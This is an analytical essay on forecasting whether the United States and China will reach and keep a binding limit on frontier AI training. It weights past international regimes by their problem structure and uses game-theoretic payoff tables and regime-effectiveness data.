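# Weighting historical regimes by the problem structure they share with AI governance

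## Why past regimes should not all count equally

An international regime is the set of rules, procedures and organisations through which states govern one issue, usually built around one or more agreements. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, consists of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, and a group of supplier countries that coordinate their export rules. States have built other regimes for the ozone layer, whaling, bank capital, civil aviation and biological weapons. People who want to know whether governments will reach and keep agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) often look to past regimes for evidence.

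Past regimes have had mixed results. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union promised not to make biological weapons, then ran a large secret programme to make them. A forecaster who counts both as equally good evidence about AI assumes that a ban on refrigerator gases resembles the AI problem exactly as much as a ban on weapons does, which is hard to believe. Some past regimes should count for more than others, though it is hard to say how much more and on what grounds.

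### The basic terms

Scholars often use "regime" more broadly than the definition above. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) included shared principles and norms alongside rules and decision-making procedures, and distinguished regimes from ad hoc agreements that change whenever power or interests do. The narrower definition is easier to use for counting cases. It probably leaves out little, at least for the environment, because nearly all environmental regimes include a formal agreement, according to the preface of a survey by Levy, Young and Zürn.

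A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The base rate is the share of those past cases in which the outcome occurred. If a student finished nine of her last ten essays on the final day, her base rate for doing so again is 90%, whatever she has planned for the eleventh. People tend to trust their plans over the base rate. *Outside view*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before.

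Almost anyone could dispute the choice of reference class for an AI treaty. The class could be treaties in general, arms control agreements, deals between two rivals, or attempts to regulate a new industry. Each choice gives a different base rate, and we can't tell which is right from the idea of a base rate alone.

Problem structure offers a way to choose. The term covers the features of an issue that make cooperation on it easy or hard, whatever institution states build to handle it. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, takes an example from Harold Jacobson and Edith Brown Weiss. Only a limited number of factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas millions of people could smuggle endangered species. The convention on trade in those species was therefore much harder to enforce than the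 Montreal Protocol, and better drafting would not have made the smugglers fewer. (Researchers call a problem benign when states' interests largely coincide and malign when they conflict.)

### The question

The forecast is about whether the United States and China will agree to a binding limit on frontier AI training and, if they do, whether both will keep it for ten years. Frontier training means the very large computing runs that produce the most capable models. A limit is binding if each government has a legal obligation to the other to keep it, so a joint statement of good intentions would not qualify.

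As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed to a limit on AI training, though they are talking. In September they agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. His account, reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), did not mention a limit on training. Neither government has explained how the military agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while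 Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). In Krasner's terms, this is at most an ad hoc agreement and still some way from a regime.

### Reached and kept

The question has two parts, and each needs its own outcome measure. A past case counts as "reached" if states concluded an agreement limiting the activity. It counts as "kept" if the major powers bound by the central limit observed it for ten years after it took effect. The chance of both is a product:

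chance of reached and kept = chance of reached × chance of kept, given reached

If a forecaster put the first factor at 20% and the second at 50%, the chance that the two countries would both reach a limit and keep it would be 10%. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

People who argue about AI diplomacy tend to conflate the chance that an agreement is reached with the chance that it is kept. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* claims within two sentences that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and that it has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. Someone who accepts only the first claim should lower their estimate of the chance that an agreement is reached, but not of the chance that it is kept. The two could even move in opposite directions, since a government that signs very little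 may sign only what it intends to honour.

The two measures also need different evidence. A forecaster can learn whether states keep agreements only from those that took effect. Estimating how often states reach agreement also requires counting failed negotiations. A list of famous treaties leaves these out, so a forecaster who looked only at treaties would conclude that states always reach agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts one failed negotiation, in which the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body.

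A treaty can stay in force for years while a party breaks its main rule, so its time in force does not show how long it was kept. Under Article 42 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty ends only through its own provisions or those of the Convention, so a violation does not end it automatically. Article 60, in the text reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), gives the other party to a two-country treaty the right to invoke a serious violation as a ground for ending or suspending it. That party may prefer to do nothing, because partial restraint may suit it better than none or because an accusation might expose its spies. If it knows the facts and carries on as though the treaty were sound, it can lose that right under Article 45.

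Krasner describes the same gap in the older regime that protects envoys. Spies work under diplomatic cover and governments bug embassies, in breach of its rules, yet the regime survives, and the secrecy of the breaches is a sign that nobody is openly challenging its principles. Similarly, if someone secretly conducted a training run above an agreed limit, the treaty would survive and diplomats would keep meeting under it. But that would do little to reassure anyone who wanted the limit because of what large training runs might produce.

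The measure can't count violations that nobody has discovered. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, but the Russian government acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1992. A forecaster who scored the case in 1985 could easily have missed the violation. Past regimes with weak inspection may therefore seem to have had better compliance than they did.

### What a weight does to the estimate

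Of four past regimes, the major powers complied with two and broke two. If all four count equally, the estimated chance that the parties will comply with a new agreement is 50%.

Now suppose one of the kept regimes faced a problem much closer to the AI problem than the other three regimes did, and the forecaster counts it three times. The kept regimes then carry a weight of 3 + 1 = 4 out of 6, and the estimate rises to 67%. If the close match is one of the broken regimes instead, the kept ones carry 2 out of 6, and the estimate falls to 33%.

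| Weights | Kept weight ÷ total weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All four count once | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |
| One kept regime counts three times | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| One broken regime counts three times | 2 ÷ 6 | 33% |
| One kept regime counts seven times | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |

Two forecasters who agree on every historical fact can thus end up 33 percentage points apart because they disagree about which regime most resembles AI. But getting close to certainty requires putting a lot of weight on one regime. To reach 80%, that regime has to count seven times as much as each of the others, and a forecaster who gives that number should be able to justify the weighting.

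### Favourite analogies, flat averages and weights

Most arguments from history put all their weight on one or two cases. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes enforceable limits on AI, warns that the Washington Naval Treaty (a 1922 limit on battleships) and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. An advocate of a deal can reply with the Montreal Protocol, but neither side's examples give the other a reason to change its mind. Nuclear technology is the most common choice in proposals about catastrophic AI risk, and Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on it. She defends the comparison because it supplies concepts, warnings and bold ideas even where the technologies differ. That seems right, but estimating a probability takes more than one case, because a single case can only give 0% or 100%.

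At the other extreme, a forecaster could average every treaty equally. This prevents the forecaster from picking cases to suit a conclusion, but the result then depends most on the subjects on which states sign treaties most often. By Mitchell's 2006 count, states had negotiated more than 50 multilateral fisheries agreements since 1950. A flat average would give those agreements together more than 50 times the weight of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

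Weighting by likeness falls between the two. It counts every case in the class but gives more weight to those most similar to AI. There is some evidence that this works in other fields. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that forming a reference class of analogies for private-equity investment decisions did better than relying on a few that the decision maker already knew. They also found that a method combining a reference class with judgements of similarity forecast film revenue better than regression models, the standard statistical tool.

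What works for films probably does not carry over very far to treaties. Studios release films every year into roughly the same market, so a new film resembles many earlier ones. Arms control regimes are few and differ from one another. If the AI problem turns out to be less like any past regime than the past regimes are like one another, a weighted average is an analogy with numbers attached. The numbers still help, since a critic can see which judgement produced the answer and change it, but they do not make the past regimes more similar to AI governance.

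### What weighting assumes

Weighting regimes by shared features assumes that those features affect the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gave triple weight to every treaty signed in the same month of the year as the AI agreement. The estimate would move to 67% or 33%, but the change would be meaningless because the month of signing doesn't affect the outcome.

Problem structure is a better basis for weighting past regimes than their dates. Mitchell points out that an institution may perform well because its designers did good work or because they had an easy problem, and that problem structure also influences which institutions states build. This makes it hard for a scholar to isolate the effect of good design. It matters less to a forecaster, who needs only the total effect of structure, including any effect it has through design, as long as AI negotiators respond to their problem roughly as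 earlier negotiators did to theirs.

A more basic objection comes from Susan Strange, whose view Krasner sets out. She thought that regimes have little or no force of their own, and that international arrangements are easily upset once bargaining power or national interests change. Her point about regimes does not undermine weighting, which compares problems and does not need institutions to be powerful. Her point about bargaining power is harder to answer, because if the balance between Washington and Beijing in year eight of an agreement decides whether they keep a limit, features scored at the time of signing will predict rather little.

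Nor is there an agreed list of features to score. Mitchell found at least sixteen in one study and a handful of broad ones in another. The five here are a choice, and somebody else could reasonably choose differently:

- Dual use: whether the same technology serves both armed forces and the civilian economy.
- Verifiability: whether each side can detect violations in time, at a cost in disclosed secrets that both accept.
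- Role of private firms: how far companies, as opposed to governments, own and run the activity.
- Pace of technical change: how quickly the technology outgrows a rule that negotiators have written for it.
- Distributional stakes: how unevenly the gains and losses from a limit fall on the parties.

Scores on these features apply to a particular agreement, since "AI" as a whole is too broad to score. Vermeer (2024) similarly suggests in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, while the early Internet's model may suit AI that poses minimal risk.

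The forecaster first specifies the exact agreement to be forecast and scores it on the five features. The forecaster then lists past cases, including failed negotiations, and scores them on the same features, ideally before looking up how each one ended. Each past case gets a similarity weight, which shrinks as its distance from the AI case grows. A weighted average of the outcomes gives one estimate of whether the agreement will be reached and another of whether it will be kept. Finally, the forecaster tries the method on past regimes whose outcomes are already known, and varies the scores to see how much the estimates change.

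## Deciding which AI agreement is being forecast and how hard its problem is

To score an AI agreement, a forecaster needs an account of what makes some international problems harder than others. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, gave one in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), written with Edward Miles and others. As Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues summarize it in *Intergovernmental Institutions*, the arrangement of states' interests and power makes a problem benign or malign. Underdal wanted to explain why some environmental regimes work and others fail, but very little of his theory is specific to the environment.

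### What makes a problem malign

The theory's central concept is incongruity, a gap between what benefits one state and what benefits all states together. A country that burns coal gets all of the electricity but only a share of the warming, so it burns more than would be best for everybody. Rivalry creates the same gap, because a state may count a competitor's loss as its own gain. AI training involves some of both. The country that trains a more capable model gets most of the benefit, while the rest of the world bears part of the risk that the model goes wrong.

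Asymmetry makes negotiation harder. Parties are asymmetric when they stand in different positions, like a country that pollutes a river and the country downstream that drinks from it. The upstream country gains nothing from a clean-up unless somebody pays it. Mitchell and colleagues note that states negotiate more easily when each both causes the problem and suffers from it.

Underdal also looked at cleavages, the lines along which the parties divide. If two states quarrel over fish but need each other for trade, their cleavages cut across each other and each has a reason to make some concessions. When the same two sides oppose each other on every issue, the cleavages reinforce each other, and a small concession on one issue can look like a defeat in a larger contest.

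As Mitchell recounts, Underdal and his co-authors consider uncertainty and problem-solving capacity alongside malignity. Uncertainty is how poorly the parties understand the problem. Problem-solving capacity depends on the institutions already in place, the distribution of power among the parties, and the skill and energy of the people pushing for a deal. The whaling treaty is a good example of the role of institutions. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it let members set quotas by a three-quarters majority, and in 1982 they banned commercial whaling even though most whaling states opposed the ban. Their example of skill is Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme during the ozone talks, which succeeded before the science was settled.

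Capacity does not quite fit within problem structure, because a voting rule belongs to an institution, not to the issue. A forecaster can avoid this problem by counting only the capacity that exists before the new negotiation starts.

Underdal mostly placed problems on a single scale from benign to malign. Mitchell objects that a combined score hides the separate features that would predict how states design an agreement. Underdal knew the scale was simple and defended it on empirical grounds. Mitchell's objection has some force for a forecaster, because two problems can be equally malign for quite different reasons. For example, states might gain by cheating in one, while the benefits all go to one side in the other. Inspectors help prevent cheating but don't make benefits less lopsided, so a past regime that solved one problem is weak evidence about the other. Scoring five features separately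 avoids treating the two problems as alike.

### Older ways of sorting problems

Underdal drew on earlier typologies. Arthur Stein (1983) distinguished two kinds of problem. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a radio frequency for ships in distress, states only have to settle on the same course of action. In a collaboration problem, such as limiting warships, each state is tempted to break the deal afterwards. Lisa Martin (1992) kept both and added two more. In an assurance problem, each state will cooperate as long as it is sure the other will. In a suasion problem, one strong state would act even on its own, and has to persuade or push the others to stop free-riding.

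Volker Rittberger and Michael Zürn (1990) distinguished conflicts over values, over means, and over two sorts of goods. A state cares how much it has of an absolutely assessed good, but with a relatively assessed good it cares whether it has more than a rival. They expected regimes to form much more readily over absolutely assessed goods. AI supplies both sorts. A drug that a model helps to discover is worth the same to American patients whether or not China has it too, but a military capability gives an advantage only if the other side lacks it.

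Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal (2001) listed distribution problems, enforcement problems, the number of actors and the asymmetries among them, and uncertainty. Enforcement problems correspond roughly to Underdal's incongruity, and distribution problems overlap with his asymmetry. They define uncertainty more broadly than he does, including doubt about what other states want and what they are secretly doing. Their main addition is the number of actors. Mitchell and colleagues report that problems among a few states, such as those that share a river or hunt polar bears, are easier to resolve than global ones. By that measure, an AI limit between two countries looks fairly promising.

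A forecaster does not need to choose among these lists. They overlap heavily, and a forecaster mostly needs them to judge whether each party prefers the agreement to having none and whether a party that has signed would gain by cheating. Simple game-theory models define both conditions precisely.

### Three games

In the tables that follow, the United States chooses a row and China chooses a column. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by switching alone.

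The first kind of problem is coordination. For example, two governments may each have drafted a format for warning the other about AI accidents, but the warnings only work if both use the same one.

| | China uses US format | China uses Chinese format |
|---|---|---|
| US uses US format | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| US uses Chinese format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

There are two obvious equilibria, one for each format. Each side would like its own draft to win, but once they have settled on either, a government that switched alone would drop to 0, so the agreement enforces itself. Talking still matters a lot, because without it the two could end up in a third equilibrium, in which each picks at random and chooses its own format 60% of the time. They would then match only 48% of the time and average 1.2 each, which is worse than giving in and getting 2.

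The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of an arms race:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2, even though each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

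A treaty can rescue them if the game goes on for years. Suppose each side keeps the limit until it catches the other cheating, and races for good after that. A cheater gains 1 a year until the other side finds out, and loses 1 a year from then on. Let *d* be how much a government values next year's payoff relative to this year's, and *k* the number of years it can hide the violation. Keeping the limit is worth 3 a year. Cheating is worth 4 a year for *k* years and 2 a year afterwards. Keeping it pays when

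3 ≥ 4(1 − dᵏ) + 2dᵏ, which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ ½

A government that values next year at 90% of this year would cheat only if it expected to go undetected for at least seven years, while one that values next year at 60% would cheat if it could go undetected for two years. This is why inspection matters so much in collaboration problems and hardly at all in coordination problems.

Now change one thing. Let the United States prefer a race to mutual restraint, and leave China's preferences as they were.

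| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Racing is still each side's best choice whatever the other does, so both race. But the United States now gets 3, more than the 2 it would get from mutual restraint. In this situation, called deadlock, neither perfect inspection nor patience would help, because one party doesn't want the deal.

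One party can sometimes pay a reluctant one to agree. Mitchell and colleagues explain that under the 1911 fur seal treaty, Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop hunting altogether. In the table above, though, mutual restraint would give China 1 more than a race and the United States 1 less. Even if the two could trade these payoffs like money, China's gain would only cover the US loss, leaving no surplus to make a bargain worthwhile. For a payment to work, China would have to want restraint more than the United States wanted to race.

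Two countries will race in both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock, so a forecaster cannot tell from the racing alone which one they are in.

Mitchell warns that distinctions that are clear in a two-player table are hard to apply to problems with many parties and many motives. An agreement between the United States and China fits the tables better than most environmental treaties do, although neither government is a single player. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent played down differences he had described between Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions, AsiaOne reported.

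### What governments have agreed and proposed

"AI governance" covers several of these games. At their September summit in Washington, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to open a channel for AI incidents alongside the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Both governments have confirmed the agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House's. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

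The US-China AI dialogue poses a very benign problem because neither side has to give up anything it is building. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

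It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming on 17 November, as did Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") on 24 November. Bessent had said before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that it would advance the dialogue, but his account afterwards, as reported by AsiaOne, did not mention the dialogue.

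The incident channel is a harder case than it looks. Setting it up is a coordination problem, because the two sides need a shared list of what to report and someone at each end to respond. They have not published such a list. Stan points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

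However, a government whose leading laboratory has just lost control of a model may not want to use the channel to tell its rival. At that moment the problem is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to hear the other's bad news and keep quiet about its own. Some people on the Chinese side seem to expect this, since they want to discuss penalties, which a pure coordination problem would not need. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the November agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two governments to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to do so.

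The leaders' November understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI raises the same doubt. According to AsiaOne, Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition". In Underdal's terms, he was calling the problem benign. That may be right for decisions about nuclear weapons, where neither side wants a machine to start a war. It is less obviously right for air defence or drones, where a side that waits for a person to decide could lose the engagement, so each would be tempted to drop the rule first.

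The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments by companies, with no foreign party. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The companies may well face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves, since a firm that spends time on audits could lose ground to one that doesn't. But they are subject to a government that could turn the promises into law. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so the accord's success or failure would be poor evidence about a treaty.

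*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out plans for a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. States would give up almost nothing by endorsing human oversight as a principle, which makes that part nearly benign. They would give up more by accepting independent checks, which would let outsiders look at valuable models. The Compact would also need many signatures, and that of the United States, one of the most important, looks doubtful. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

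Some proposed agreements would regulate training itself. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. Each country would ban undeclared runs above that size but could still train any model it liked if it gave notice. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which a jointly run technical secretariat would check.

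Daley thinks such a deal is plausible if three conditions hold. Both sides must expect AI development to continue, neither can expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up must outweigh the benefit of concealment. The problem is then a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides gain from warning each other but each would rather hide its own training runs. A cap on training would require much more, because neither country could carry out runs above a certain size even if it declared them.

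| Agreement or proposal | Parties | Limits training? | Closest game | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | US, China | No | None: both gain by taking part | Agreed; November exchange unconfirmed |
| Incident channel | US, China | No | Coordination to set up, prisoner's dilemma to use | Agreed; no public definition of "incident" |
| White House accord | US government, companies | No | Prisoner's dilemma among firms, with a government able to enforce | Voluntary commitments |
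| Manchester Compact | Many states | No | Nearly benign on principles, harder on independent checks | Proposed |
| Declaration of large runs | US, China | Only undeclared runs | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Proposed by Daley |
| Cap on training | US, China | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | No agreement |

### Scoring the agreement, not the technology

Every row of that table involves the same technology, and most involve the same two main governments, but the difficulty ranges from trivial to perhaps impossible. A forecaster who gave "AI" a single score would have to apply it to every row.

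Nuclear testing is a useful precedent. Early in 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, the negotiators never got their comprehensive ban, but later that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection. Both negotiations involved the same two governments and the same weapons, so someone who had scored "nuclear weapons" as a single problem in January 1963 could not have distinguished the ban that failed from the one that was signed.

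The depth of an agreement also affects what compliance means. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued that states keep shallow obligations because these require little change, and tend to break deep ones when the change proves too burdensome. Mitchell and colleagues take the claim seriously, though they think institutions can still alter what states do. The claim implies that a smoothly running AI dialogue would be rather weak evidence about whether states would comply with a cap. It also implies that "a cap" is still too vague, because if the two countries set the limit at a hundred times the largest run anyone was planning, both would comply for years without changing their plans.

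The forecast therefore needs a fuller description of the binding limit. Under this limit, the United States and China would each agree to prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, both on their own territory and by their own companies abroad. The amount would be low enough to stop runs that companies in at least one of the two countries would otherwise carry out within two years. Neither a declaration rule nor a dialogue counts as this agreement. Each would need its own forecast, which would probably be higher.

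The cap poses a hard problem when judged by Underdal's elements. Incongruity is high because a country that secretly broke the cap could gain a great deal. Asymmetry is also high because the United States currently leads in computing power, and the level of the cap determines who bears the burden. For example, a limit just above China's largest run would stop only American companies.

The divisions between the United States and China mostly reinforce each other. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. Trade partly offsets these divisions.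 In the same report, Bessent says that the United States does not want to separate the two economies, and the governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods. That gives them something to exchange, though it is small compared with what either might think is at stake in AI.

Problem-solving capacity is low. No existing body could administer a cap, and Kratsios's remarks suggest that the current administration would resist creating a global body. However, the leaders meet often, with a fourth meeting of the year due in mid-December, so a lack of contact would not delay a deal that both wanted.

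Uncertainty is high, but that doesn't rule out an agreement and may even favor one. The ozone talks succeeded under scientific uncertainty. According to Daley, a warning agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. Two governments have more reason to call off a race when they don't know who would win.

### If a lead in AI would be decisive

Whether the cap is a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock depends largely on what the leader believes it would win. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 60 to the United States, on a scale where 100 is a permanent, decisive lead and 0 is permanent inferiority, and Washington might think it has a 70% chance of winning if both race. By comparison, a temporary lead might leave the winner at 65 and the loser at 35.

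| What happens | Value to US if a lead is decisive | Value to US if a lead is temporary |
|---|---|---|
| US races alone | 100 | 65 |
| Both race | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 | 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 35 = 56 |
| Both restrain | 60 | 60 |
| US restrains alone | 0 | 35 |

The United States prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race if its lead is temporary, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. A decisive lead reverses that preference and makes the game deadlock. China, with a 30% chance of winning, prefers mutual restraint in both cases. Daley describes this asymmetry. If a large enough lead is decisive, a country that is behind may welcome monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to join.

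Each government's choice also depends on how confident it is of winning. If each gave itself a 50% chance, a race for a decisive lead would be worth 50 to each, and both would prefer restraint. If each gave itself a 70% chance, both would prefer to race, even though the two estimates can't both be right.

The most direct reply from people who doubt the deadlock is that leads don't last. A follower can improve its algorithms and get more from the same chips, and Daley points out that letting a model reason for longer can add abilities without a new training run. This makes a cap on training easier to agree on but also less useful, because anything that helps a follower catch up also helps it get around the cap. People who believe in the deadlock can also answer that a short lead may be enough. If a leader could disable a rival's programme within a few months, it would not matter that the rival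 could have caught up in a year.

Another reply is that even if the lead would be decisive, the race itself is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that racing ends in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Then a mutual race is worth 0.8 × 70 = 56 to the United States, less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint, and the deadlock becomes a dilemma again. In this example, any risk above about 14% has that effect. Above 40%, even racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the game becomes Martin's assurance problem, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to. This reply seems stronger to me, but it can persuade only governments that believe the risk is that high.

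American officials talk as if a lead matters. Berkowitz reported that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing in the AI race. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But a government in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would talk much the same way, because racing is its best choice there too. Washington's response to a serious offer of a limit it could fully verify would be a better test.

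Until somebody runs that test, a forecaster has to put a probability on each game. Suppose the chance of a dilemma is 40% and the chance of deadlock is 60%, and the two countries would agree on a cap 25% of the time in a dilemma and 2% of the time in deadlock. The chance of agreement is then 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 11%. Raising the chance of a dilemma to 60% raises the chance of agreement to about 16%.

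The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive mostly lowers the chance that states agree to a cap, because a government that prefers a race to a mutual cap has no reason to sign one. A government could also come to believe this after signing. If it decided in year six that the next model would settle the contest, it would want to leave or cheat.

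## How much problem structure has mattered in past regimes

Underdal's account suggests that a cap on AI training would be one of the harder agreements to make work. Two research teams have gathered data on past regimes that can partly test whether the features he named affect results. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) analyses the two datasets side by side. Underdal helped build one dataset and Breitmeier and Young the other, so they knew the data well but were hardly neutral about its worth.

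### The two datasets

*Environmental Regime Effectiveness* presents the results of the Oslo-Seattle Project, which covers 14 regimes. The team split the regimes into components, and into phases before and after a major change, which gave 44 cases, 37 of them usable. Team members wrote case studies and then scored them. They scored malignancy (how far the parties' interests conflict) from 1, for a problem the parties saw as mostly benign, to 4, for one they saw as strongly malign.

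The International Regimes Database covers 23 regimes, which its builders divided into 92 elements. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently scored 80 of the elements, and one expert scored the other 12. The resulting 172 sets of scores provide far fewer than 172 independent pieces of evidence, because most elements were scored twice and elements of the same regime share members and much of their history.

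Neither team simply recorded whether states kept their promises. The Oslo-Seattle coders judged how much behaviour had improved compared with what would have happened without the regime. They also judged how close the result came to the collective optimum, the point at which no state could gain more without another losing. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, gives a formula that combines the two comparisons:

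effectiveness = (actual result − result without the regime) ÷ (best possible result − result without the regime)

If a river would carry 100 tonnes of a pollutant without a regime and 20 tonnes at the optimum, a regime that cuts the load to 60 tonnes scores (60 − 100) ÷ (20 − 100) = 0.5.

Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) report in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* that the Oslo-Seattle team kept the two comparisons apart and used rough rankings instead of exact quantities. The team estimated the optimum from good outside sources where it could find them, and otherwise relied on the case specialist's judgement. Hovi and colleagues also report that Young has questioned whether experts can reliably say what would have happened without a regime.

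Hindsight is a related worry, because an expert who knows that a regime failed may be quicker to call its problem malign. For regimes in both datasets, different coders gave malignancy scores that did not differ systematically. That is mildly reassuring, although both sets of coders knew how the regimes had turned out.

Breitmeier and colleagues scored compliance in the International Regimes Database by multiplying how far members complied by how much of that compliance the regime caused. A treaty whose members would all have complied anyway therefore gets a low score, though a forecaster would count it as kept. Such treaties mostly deal with benign problems, so these scores may understate how much a benign problem helps an agreement last.

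### Odds and correlations

Underdal's analysis of the Oslo-Seattle cases shows the starkest contrast. When a high-capacity system dealt with a well-understood problem that was not malign, the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 (a 95% chance). When a low-capacity system dealt with a malign and poorly understood problem, the odds were 1 to 8 (an 11% chance).

The proposed cap on AI training fits the description of the bad case rather well, but we shouldn't take 11% as the chance that it would be kept. The 11% refers to improved behaviour under regimes that already existed, not to ten years of compliance. There are only 37 cases in all, so both groups are small, and recoding a single case could shift its group's percentage noticeably. The groups also differ in both capacity and problem structure, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the 84-point gap comes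 from structure.

Partial correlations help separate the contributions of the main variables. A correlation measures how closely two variables move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A partial correlation measures this after allowing for a third variable. Breitmeier and colleagues allowed for each of the other main variables in turn and averaged the results.

| Dataset and outcome | Uncertainty | Malignancy |
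|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle: behavioural change | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Oslo-Seattle: problem-solving | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| International Regimes Database: compliance due to the regime | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| International Regimes Database: change in the problem due to the regime | −0.20 | −0.31 |

All the correlations are negative, as the theory predicts, but none is large. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for. In the Oslo-Seattle data, uncertainty accounts for about 13% of the variation in behavioural change and malignancy for about 1%. In the International Regimes Database, malignancy accounts for about 7% of the variation in compliance.

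The apparent difference between the datasets on malignancy may be due to chance. The Oslo-Seattle correlations come from only 29 to 35 cases, so a measured correlation of −0.11 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.45 to +0.25. The other correlation, −0.27, is well within that range.

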